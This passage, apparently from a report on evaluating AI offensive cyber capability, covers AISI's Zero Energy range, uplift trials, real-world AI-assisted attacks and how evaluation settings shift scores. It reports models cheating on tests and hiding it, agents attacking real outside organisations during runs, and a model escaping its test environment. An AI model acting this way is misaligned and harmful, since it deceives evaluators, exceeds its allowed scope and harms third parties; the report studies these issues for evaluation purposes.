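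AISI also cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not solve the range under the conditions AISI used, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Its failures are therefore weak evidence that it cannot attack a hardened network.

### How Zero Energy differed from a real target

Much of AISI's technical report covers the limits of the test. Some limits probably made the attack easier than it would be on a real, well-defended network, and others made it harder. The effects in the table are inferred from the conditions that Zorz and Thesis9 describe.

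| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the model's chances |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards | Higher than for the public version |
| Nobody monitored the network or responded to attacks | Higher |
| A configuration error gave the models extra internal access | Higher |
| AISI had turned off some Windows protections, which worked poorly on its virtual machines | Higher |
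| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Higher |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear: fewer openings, but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Lower |
| No human guided the models | Lower |

The configuration error mainly limits what the test can show about breaking in. AISI had meant the models to compromise the network's outward-facing machines before they could reach its protected services, but a router error let them reach those services directly. They still had no login details, but AISI says they were in effect starting from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

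The error therefore removed the same stage that earlier ranges had left out, so none of the three ranges shows whether a model can break into a company from outside. This gap matters less because real attackers do not always have to break in themselves. They can buy stolen login details or use access that another intruder has left behind. Similarly, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, reports that one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier.

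The error also makes it harder to call Zero Energy hardened. AISI planted no attack route, but it left a mistake that helped the attacker. Real networks contain mistakes too, even after their owners have paid experts to look for them, so an attack that benefits from one is realistic. It is still weaker evidence than a success against a network that worked as its designers intended. The missing updates and protections also weaken the evidence, because a company that had installed every update and could run all the Windows protections would have been a harder target, though nobody has measured how much harder.

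Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do if somebody gets around them or obtains a version that lacks them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests and offers a more permissive version to security professionals it has approved. An ordinary customer who asked the public model to attack a company might get no useful help, and AISI says its results do not describe that situation.

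### The missing defenders

The most important omission is probably the lack of people defending the network. Zero Energy ran automated security software, which makes it more demanding than The Last Ones, but nobody investigated suspicious activity, cut off a compromised machine or changed a stolen password. AISI says the results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

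The length of the runs suggests how much a defending team might change the outcome. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days and GPT-6.2 Astra's more than 15 hours. An organisation with staff on duty around the clock would have many chances to notice an attack of that length, especially while the attacker was experimenting with its systems. But the fastest run would fit into a single night, when many organisations have nobody watching. Defenders will also have less time to notice attacks if models keep getting faster.

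RAND argues that evaluators should stop relying on puzzles and passive, vulnerable systems and should include active defenders. AISI has wanted to do this since at least April, but it is difficult. Even a single human defender would have to work about 180 hours to cover twelve 15-hour runs. People also learn between runs and perform better on some days than others, so two models might face different levels of defence. An automated defender would be cheaper and more consistent, but the score would then depend partly on how good that defender was. A model might learn to avoid one defensive program but not a competent human team.

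Even in a test without defenders, evaluators could count the alerts that a model sets off, or work out when a typical security team would have stepped in. This would distinguish an attack that triggers an alarm in the first ten minutes from one that triggers none until the end, though it would not show how the model reacts to being caught.

### What AISI and the NCSC concluded

AISI concludes from Zero Energy that the two Astra models could, without human help, compromise a more secure network than The Last Ones, using routes that AISI had not deliberately put there. The evidence is strong if "more secure" means more secure than a deliberately vulnerable range, not as secure as the best real networks. AISI also says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework.

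AISI also concludes that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. No model from April took the Zero Energy test, so this conclusion depends on comparing different ranges through GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted both. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had finished in only three of ten attempts in April, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The Astra models then succeeded at Zero Energy every time. This is good evidence that Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones and that the Astra models are well ahead of the best model AISI had tested in April. It doesn't show how far ahead they are, and AISI acknowledges that it can't precisely quantify the difference in difficulty between the two ranges. The results also don't show whether OpenAI's models are better than its competitors' models, which AISI plans to test on Zero Energy later.

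AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It believes the models can probably do more than the test showed, and better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could all improve the results. This is a sound way to read a success, since a model that has completed an attack has shown that it can do so under those conditions and may be able to do more. But the floor applies only to the test environment, and the same models could do worse on a network with an alert security team.

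The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It warned against treating the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC also said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British organisations' networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. It added that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date.

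The NCSC goes further than AISI here because it is making a judgement about real organisations. To do that, it has to combine the test results with what it knows about the state of British networks. The range results alone can't show whether the models threaten one company in a hundred or half of them, because they contain no information about how many companies have weak defences.

### From a range score to uplift

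A range measures what a model can do alone, and AISI did not measure how much the models in Zero Energy would help a human attacker. A beginner who can get a model running without safeguards and give it access to the network might achieve roughly what the model achieves alone, though many would struggle with that setup or fail to notice when the model has gone wrong.

A range score could overstate or understate how much a model helps an expert. Someone who can already complete The Last Ones would mainly save time by using a model that also completes it. But a model that fails on its own may still help an expert a lot. If the model stops after step 18 and the expert knows how to do step 19, the two together could finish an attack that the model could not finish alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy therefore don't show that it would be useless to a professional attacking a similar network.

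## Studies of people using AI, and records of real attacks

Direct evidence of uplift has to come from studying people who use models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that existing evaluations have focused on AI working alone. AISI's December report on Zero Energy also did this, and did not measure how much AI helps a human attacker. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published its own trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, but AISI did commission one from RAND. A few smaller studies and a growing record of real attacks provide further evidence.

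### The RAND trial

RAND ran its randomised controlled trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that 157 people took part, half with access to AI tools and half without. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, but the trial did not cover expert attackers. Participants attempted three attack chains involving network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI group used, as chatbots, leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

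On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

RAND's trial may have been too small to detect a real uplift. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and 30% of them finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 18-point difference. The trial is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent attackers within a working day, but it doesn't rule out a smaller gain,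 which could still matter if thousands of novices tried.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but did not help equally at every later stage. If they are right, chatbots may have increased the number of people who attempt an attack more than the number who can finish one.

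Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the AI group's finishers would include more slow people, and the true speedup would be larger than the measured one.

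Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. AISI turned off the Astra models' cyber safeguards when testing them on its ranges, so the trial came closer to measuring the help an ordinary customer gets. An attacker running an open-weight model without safeguards would avoid those delays, but might have to use a less capable model.

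### How quickly the trial became outdated

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. People in the trial had worked for up to eight hours with a chatbot and almost never solved the harder challenges. The retest reflects what AI could do in April 2026, so newer models had already outperformed the trial's participants when RAND published the trial on 28 May.

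RAND concludes that anybody who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is a plausible inference, but researchers, not novices, set up the agent and dealt with it when it stalled. The retest also used newer models and had them run commands themselves instead of advising a person who had to type them, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

In about eight months, the harder challenges went from too difficult for a trial to measure uplift to so easy that a new trial would mostly measure whether people could install and start an agent. To measure uplift, researchers have to find tasks between those extremes, then recruit participants, run the trial and publish the results before the next models arrive.

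The delay matters most when a trial finds little uplift, because that result provides hardly any evidence about later models. A finding of large uplift probably still holds for them, unless developers have tightened the safeguards.

### Smaller studies and hacking contests

*Script Kiddie Uplift* describes a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by AI models and others with only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

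This result looks more worrying than RAND's, but the two are compatible because someone can get one step further and still not finish the attack. Counting steps, like ExploitBench's intermediate flags, also makes it easier to detect a modest gain. How much the extra step matters depends on where it falls, since one at the start of a long attack may achieve nothing, while one at the end may give the attacker the data.

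*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of one novice using an AI agent on capture-the-flag tasks. It can show where a beginner gets stuck, but a single case cannot show how much AI helps beginners on average.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts did better at cyber defense tasks when they worked with a language model, most clearly at spotting intrusions in network data.

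*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), another study of defenders, describes a trial designed to work with fewer participants. Freelance developers fix security flaws both with and without a model, so each person serves as their own comparison. By its calculations, 60 participants are enough to detect a medium-sized effect. A standard trial with two separate groups would need about 128, and more to get separate results for novices and technical people, as RAND did. The drawback is that people may learn from the model and then do better without it. If AI mainly helps novices by teaching them the basics, this design could hide much of the uplift.

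Hacking contests have far more participants, but the teams choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs such contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices gained more.

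The contest results may reflect who chooses to use AI more than how much it helps them. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in another of the company's contests used agents, but those teams might have finished near the top anyway. Among beginners, the teams that turn to an agent might be the ones already struggling. RAND's study avoids this problem by using random assignment, although the difference it found between novices and technical participants could be due to chance.

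Records from before and after capable chatbots arrived are another possible source of evidence. CyLab, the security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has six years of logs from a contest platform. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* describes how participants' behavior began to change in 2023 and changed faster through 2025 into 2026, as challenges that used to take a long time were solved more quickly. AI is an obvious explanation, but better teaching or more published solutions may also have helped.

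### Reports of AI in real attacks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, drew the examples in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) from industry reports. In one example, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity.

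This may be the clearest public case of a beginner succeeding with AI, but the targets were easy. Trying stolen passwords on poorly protected devices takes little expertise even without AI. AI may have let the attacker try many more devices, or organise an attack that would otherwise have been too much work, but neither would show that a beginner can now do what an expert does.

In GAO's other, more sophisticated example, investigators found in June 2026 that an attacker had built a testing laboratory where AI agents tried out malicious code against various security products. This use of AI helped develop tools for later attacks and might leave no trace on a victim's network.

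AI companies can sometimes see misuse that the victims cannot. Anthropic reports that it banned a user with limited coding ability who was using Claude to develop malware. The company could see the user's requests and Claude's responses. These are good evidence that a beginner was getting help, but weaker evidence of harm, since the malware also had to work and reach a victim.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. The case is important because the attackers used a model in a real operation, not a test. However, the share of the work that AI did does not measure uplift. If a skilled group handed 90% of its work to a model but would otherwise have done all of it by hand, the model would have saved labour without making any new attack possible. That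 saving could still be dangerous if it let the same people attack many more targets. To judge whether the model enabled new or additional attacks in this campaign, evaluators would need to know what the group could have done with its own staff and existing tools.

Booz Allen, a consultancy, also reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. It considers the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a further step because a model escaped its test environment and entered another company's live network. The incident is strong evidence that AI can break into a real network, but it provides little direct evidence about uplift because no human attacker was trying to use the model.

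The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November 2026 and the most recent government report, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers made these frameworks for authorised security testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

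The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited and wrote that the agents' tools "provide no new capability", but it also described the frameworks as contributing to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if the first refers to the kinds of attack and the second to how well attackers can carry them out. Compared with people working without the frameworks, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale.

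The timing of the rise in AI-assisted attacks is not entirely clear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the agency said the increase in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The two statements may describe different things, since attackers can use AI more without exploiting any of the newly discovered vulnerabilities. Victims also report incidents late, so a rise that began in September might have become visible only in November.

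### The missing comparison

None of these records shows what would have happened without AI. Suppose investigators find signs of AI in 20 of the 200 intrusions reported one month and in 100 of the 200 three months later. AI-assisted attacks have increased fivefold, but the total has not changed, so attackers may just have switched tools. If the total had risen to 280, AI might explain the extra 80, but so might a new flaw found in popular software or a new criminal group. The NCSC's "marked rise" is a rise in AI-assisted attacks, so it is stronger evidence that attackers are adopting AI than that AI has increased the number of successful attacks.

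The records can also understate the effect. Investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, especially if the attacker asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work by hand. A company such as Anthropic can examine how customers use its models, but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. The NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Reports based on detected attacks will tend to miss the best ones, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that nothing was novel.

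Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence either. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so the agency may know more about what attackers could do before they had AI than it can publish. The Anthropic cases rely on an account from the company whose model the attackers used. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. This would make the records easier to compare, but linking an attack to a model would not show that the attack depended on the model.

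### Whether the records agree with the tests

The real attacks look much less advanced than those in the newest tests. On Zero Energy, AISI saw models develop original ways into a network that AISI had tried to secure, while the NCSC saw attackers exploit familiar weaknesses. These findings are compatible because many real attackers were using cheaper models than the ones AISI tested, and had little reason to develop original attacks when stolen passwords and neglected systems were enough.

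The records agree better with the results from The Last Ones, which showed that a model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. They also fit tests of cheaper models by XBOW, a security company. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), XBOW's head of AI says that half a year earlier open models got lost in long, complex tasks. By August, mid-priced and open models could largely handle moderately complex tasks and were affordable to run repeatedly. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September. This timing suggests that the improved models may have contributed to the rise, but XBOW did not test whether attackers were using the same models.

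The noisy attacks are also roughly what one would expect from Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did much worse at evading detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. But being noisy may be only a small disadvantage against the many organisations that don't watch their systems closely.

The evidence conflicts most on whether AI helps beginners or experts. GAO's February case and Anthropic's banned user suggest that AI is already helping beginners. But Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has attributed the growing risk of mass exploitation to people who are "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. RAND's trial weakly supports the view that novices gain, but it had no experts to compare them with. The contests suggest that experts gain, but their results cannot separate AI's help from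 the skill of the teams that chose to use it. Both groups may gain, with beginners completing simple attacks for the first time and experts doing familiar work faster and against more targets.

Incident records usually arrive after a model's release, so they can't replace testing beforehand, but evaluators can use them to check their earlier judgements. If a model that failed a cyber range is later used in successful attacks on similar networks, the evaluators may have made the range too hard, tested the wrong skills, or underestimated what a person and a model could do together.

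## How effort, settings and errors change a score

When a model fails a hacking test, the evaluator has to work out whether it lacked the skill or the conditions held it back. It may have run out of tokens, worked with a poor scaffold or refused a task it could have done. Evaluators choose most of these conditions, and their choices can greatly change a model's score. Faults in the test can also raise or lower it.

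AISI and CAISI have published many of the settings they use in cyber tests.

| Setting | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 per narrow task, usually 10 per range | Probably 1 per CTF-Archive task |
| Limit on each attempt | 2.5 or 50 million tokens on narrow tasks, 100 million on ranges | 1 million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive, 300 turns on ExploitBench |
| Scaffold | Simple and general-purpose | Simple and general-purpose |
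| Safeguards on closed-weight models | Some filters off | Filters off, refusal training on |
| Hosting of open-weight models | Not through the developers' own services | CAISI's own cloud servers |

### Attempts per task

Extra attempts raise a score only if the evaluator counts the best one. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of its attempts. Its average stays near 20% however often it tries, but it has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. OpenAI's ExploitBench scores give credit for a single success in five attempts, so they are higher than an average would be. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* excludes lucky solutions by treating a task as within a model's reach only after two successes in five attempts. The model in this example would meet that stricter standard 26% of the time.

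A small number of attempts is most misleading when all of them fail. A model that can solve a task one time in ten will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and an evaluator who concluded that it couldn't solve the task would be underestimating it. The problem is worse at high token budgets, because attempts are expensive and evaluators run fewer of them. In its April 2026 comparison on The Last Ones, AISI gave some older models 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but continued only five of those attempts up to 100 million.

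Running more attempts doesn't always make up for shortening each one. A total of 100 million tokens is enough for one long attempt or forty attempts of 2.5 million each. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, all forty short attempts would have failed.

### Token budgets

A token limit that is too low lowers a model's score. Until late 2025 this rarely mattered, because models often lost track of long tasks or got stuck after a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, reports that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

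Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold. If the model kept improving at that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, it would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. An evaluator has a practical reason to stop at 50 million, but will not have found the model's limit by then.

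Low token limits affect the hardest tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and could need billions for a week-long one. AISI estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models could complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours, though this figure is an extrapolation because the longest narrow task would take a person 12 hours.

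The same thing happens on the ranges. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit and that it expected further gains beyond it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* later found that only three of five models were still improving at the limit on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but it was already completing most of the steps and had much less left to gain. On narrow tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

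If these curves show a model's score still climbing when the tokens run out, its failure is weak evidence that it can't do the task. A curve that flattens at a low score is better evidence, but only for the scaffold and conditions tested, because a different setup might get the model past the point where it stalled.

AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result, by checking whether extra tokens still let models complete new tasks. It is also developing ways to predict results at larger budgets from runs at smaller ones. These predictions would help compare models, but a developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something would have to rely on a forecast of attempts that nobody had run.

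#### What a larger budget costs

At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At the average price, five attempts at each of its 96 narrow tasks would cost about $4,800. A government body can afford that, although staff also have to check the records, and newer models may cost more.

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of three budgets, and succeeds twice at $2 per attempt, 25 times at $10 and 30 times at $40. The cost per success falls from $100 to $40 and then rises to about $133. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which this cost is lowest. That is a sensible way to estimate what a thrifty criminal would get from the model, but it could underestimate what a state agency would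 get, because the model in this example succeeds more often at $40 per attempt than at $10.

Models given the same token limit can also differ greatly in cost. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Comparing models at equal tokens therefore favours expensive ones if the attacker is limited mainly by money. But the extra attempts help only if the cheaper model succeeds at least occasionally.

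#### CAISI's weighted tokens

CAISI's limits look much lower than AISI's, but the two institutions count tokens differently. An agent usually rereads much of the history of its attempt before each new step, so most of the tokens in a long attempt are text it has already seen. CAISI gives that repeated text very little weight:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

For example, a model might take 200 steps, write 200,000 tokens and receive 400,000 tokens of new text. If it reads an average of 100,000 tokens at each step, its total input is 20 million tokens. CAISI would count 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000, or 692,000 weighted tokens, which is within its limit of 1 million. AISI's limits cover all input and output. If that includes repeated text each time the model reads it, the same attempt would use 20.2 million tokens, about eight times AISI's lower limit.

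CAISI's limit would be stricter for a model that wrote a lot and read very little. If the model wrote 1 million tokens in a few long steps, it would reach CAISI's limit but use less than half of AISI's 2.5 million. There is no fixed way to convert one count to the other, so nobody can tell from the limits alone which institution's was looser. The weights probably reflect the price of running a model, since developers generally charge most for text a model writes, less for text it reads, and least for text it rereads.

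### Scaffolds and prompts

A weak scaffold also lowers a score. AISI acknowledges that models could do more with a stronger scaffold than the simple one it uses. CAISI uses the basic agent built into Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. A shared, simple scaffold makes models easier to compare, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one.

Booz Allen, a government contractor, found that a scaffold could substantially change its ranking of AI models. In 2026 it tested 18 models as attackers on a defended network, with no scaffold beyond the ability to issue commands. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. When the company gave Claude Sonnet a scaffold designed for attacks, the model's performance "rivaled" that of Mythos.

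The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap. Booz Allen's report does not give a new score for Sonnet, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The comparison was also unequal, because Sonnet had the scaffold and Mythos was tested without it. Mythos might have improved with it too. Some of Sonnet's gain could have come from fewer refusals, since Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setup and carry it out in another.

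Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, according to The Next Web. The company's general finding about scaffolds is still credible because it fits what happened on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 ran its own code only when the researchers used OpenAI's command-line tool. A ranking of models without scaffolds is a poor guide to which would most help an attacker who can build or download a scaffold.

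Even the wording of instructions can change a score. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Those tests didn't cover hacking, but they show that evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't know which prompt format works best for it.

This is a particular concern for open-weight models, which anyone can spend months adapting. UK AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability because it did no special elicitation for them in its July comparison. AISI did not test whether the underestimate is slight, but this is plausible because its models already had a working scaffold, so a better one would probably add less than Booz Allen's scaffold added to a model that had none. Booz Allen did not test open-weight models with optimised scaffolds either, so neither organisation's results show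 how much a determined attacker could get out of these models.

### Safeguards on or off

When a model refuses tasks, its score understates what it can do. Turning off its safeguards, which Anthropic describes as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, prevents this but gives a higher score than the public version would get.

Evaluators do not always remove every safeguard. CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as filters that a developer runs around a model, from model-level ones, which are trained into it. For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off, but left every model's refusal training in place. Some failures might therefore have been refusals, which would lower the scores. The effect seems to have been small in UK AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow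 tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI easily overcame the refusals.

Safeguards also complicate comparisons between open-weight and closed-weight models. Testing a closed-weight model with its filters off overstates the help an attacker with an ordinary account would get. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusal training, so a test that leaves the training in place could understate the help they would get. For many attackers, the practical gap between the two kinds of model may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

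### Hosting an open-weight model

Anyone who tests an open-weight model also has to decide where to run it. The developer's service is convenient, but the developer may add filters or change the model without notice. Running a copy elsewhere avoids those problems, though a mistake in the setup can make the model perform worse than it should.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores the parameters less precisely, because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its users. To check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had made the model perform worse, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). It reproduced Z.ai's results on both.

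That makes a serious hosting fault unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the model worked properly during long hacking tasks, which may involve hundreds of steps and more text than a science question. Z.ai had published no cyber scores, so CAISI could not make the same check on the tests that mattered most. Hosting can also affect which tests evaluators run, as it did for Kimi K3, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

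### Prohibited shortcuts

A model can also get a flag without showing the skill the task was meant to test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. AISI used an AI monitor to search the records of its cyber tests and found that every model it examined had sometimes tried to cheat. Without being prompted to cheat, models looked for solutions on the internet, attacked systems other than the target, or tried to get the answer from the testing software.

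The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that attempts to cheat ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI manually reviews the records behind all its published capability results and, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. Asking the models is not enough, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A careful reviewer can catch shortcuts that are visible in the model's actions, but a more capable model might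 find ones that are harder to recognise.

Counting successful cheating as success inflates a model's score, but counting it as failure can make the score too low. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 60 of 100 runs, fails honestly in 30 and cheats successfully in ten. Its score is 70% if the evaluator counts the cheating as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 67% if those runs are excluded. The 60% figure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the ten runs if the shortcut had not been available. When cheating is common enough, the choice of rule can affect the score more than the model's ability does. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

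CAISI searched its old test records for successful cheating, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. It found cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and at least 4.8% of attempts at its own version of CVE-Bench. On CVE-Bench, models sometimes produced the effect the scoring program checked for without using the flaw the task was about.

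An error of about five points would rarely change an overall judgement, but this error was not spread evenly across tasks. CAISI found that several models had used loopholes in the same few of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks. The results for those few tasks are poor evidence of the intended skill, although the average for the whole set may be roughly right.

Some prohibited shortcuts do show hacking ability. If a model breaks into the testing software instead of solving the assigned problem, evaluators are right to exclude that success from the score and to investigate it as separate evidence of what the model can do.

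### Leaked answers

Contamination, in which a model has access to answers it should not have, also raises scores. It can happen during training or during the test, and the remedies differ. New tasks, such as the recent browser flaws OpenAI used to retest GPT-6 Astra, protect against answers a model learned in training. They protect less if somebody has published a solution or left it where the model can find it. CAISI found that it had accidentally included the answer to one Cybench task in a file that models could reach.

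Internet access makes it more likely that a model will find a task's solution online during a test. In CAISI's Cybench records, GPT-5 successfully used online solutions three times and the older o3 did so once. None of the other models examined did. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but more capable agents could well be better at finding answers.

Cutting off the internet prevents this kind of leak but may make the score too low, because real attackers can look up documentation, download tools and read about known flaws. Whether looking up an answer should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that copies a published attack has not shown that it can invent one, but it may still be dangerous to an organisation that has not fixed the flaw. The NCSC's reports of attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses suggest that such unfixed flaws are common.

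### Open internet and faulty tasks

AISI's *Incident Report* shows how several of these conditions can interact. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two ranges in a series of 122 runs with seven models. It had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI stopped the tests after finding that an agent in one run had targeted a real open-source project. It later reviewed all the runs and found that agents in ten had acted against people and organisations outside the test.

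These settings were common practice in frontier evaluations and tend to raise scores compared with an offline test or a public version of the model. But AISI had also configured some of the instructions wrongly, which made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. An error like that lowers the score, because a model that stays within the limits may give up on a task it could have solved. It may also encourage cheating. AISI had previously seen a model make an unusually persistent attempt to reach AISI's testing systems during another task that a configuration error had made impossible.

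Configuration errors can also make a test easier. On Zero Energy, one error gave the models extra internal access. Anthropic has described four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it had no internet access but had connected it by mistake. If a model found an answer online in such a test, a reader of the published settings would have no reason to suspect it.

After the July incident, AISI said it would require a specific justification for internet access on its ranges, monitor tests as they run, and check more carefully that models can solve each task by the intended route. Better checks should remove some false failures. Tighter internet controls could lower scores, so any difference between range results from before and after the change may be partly due to the new conditions.

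### Deliberate underperformance

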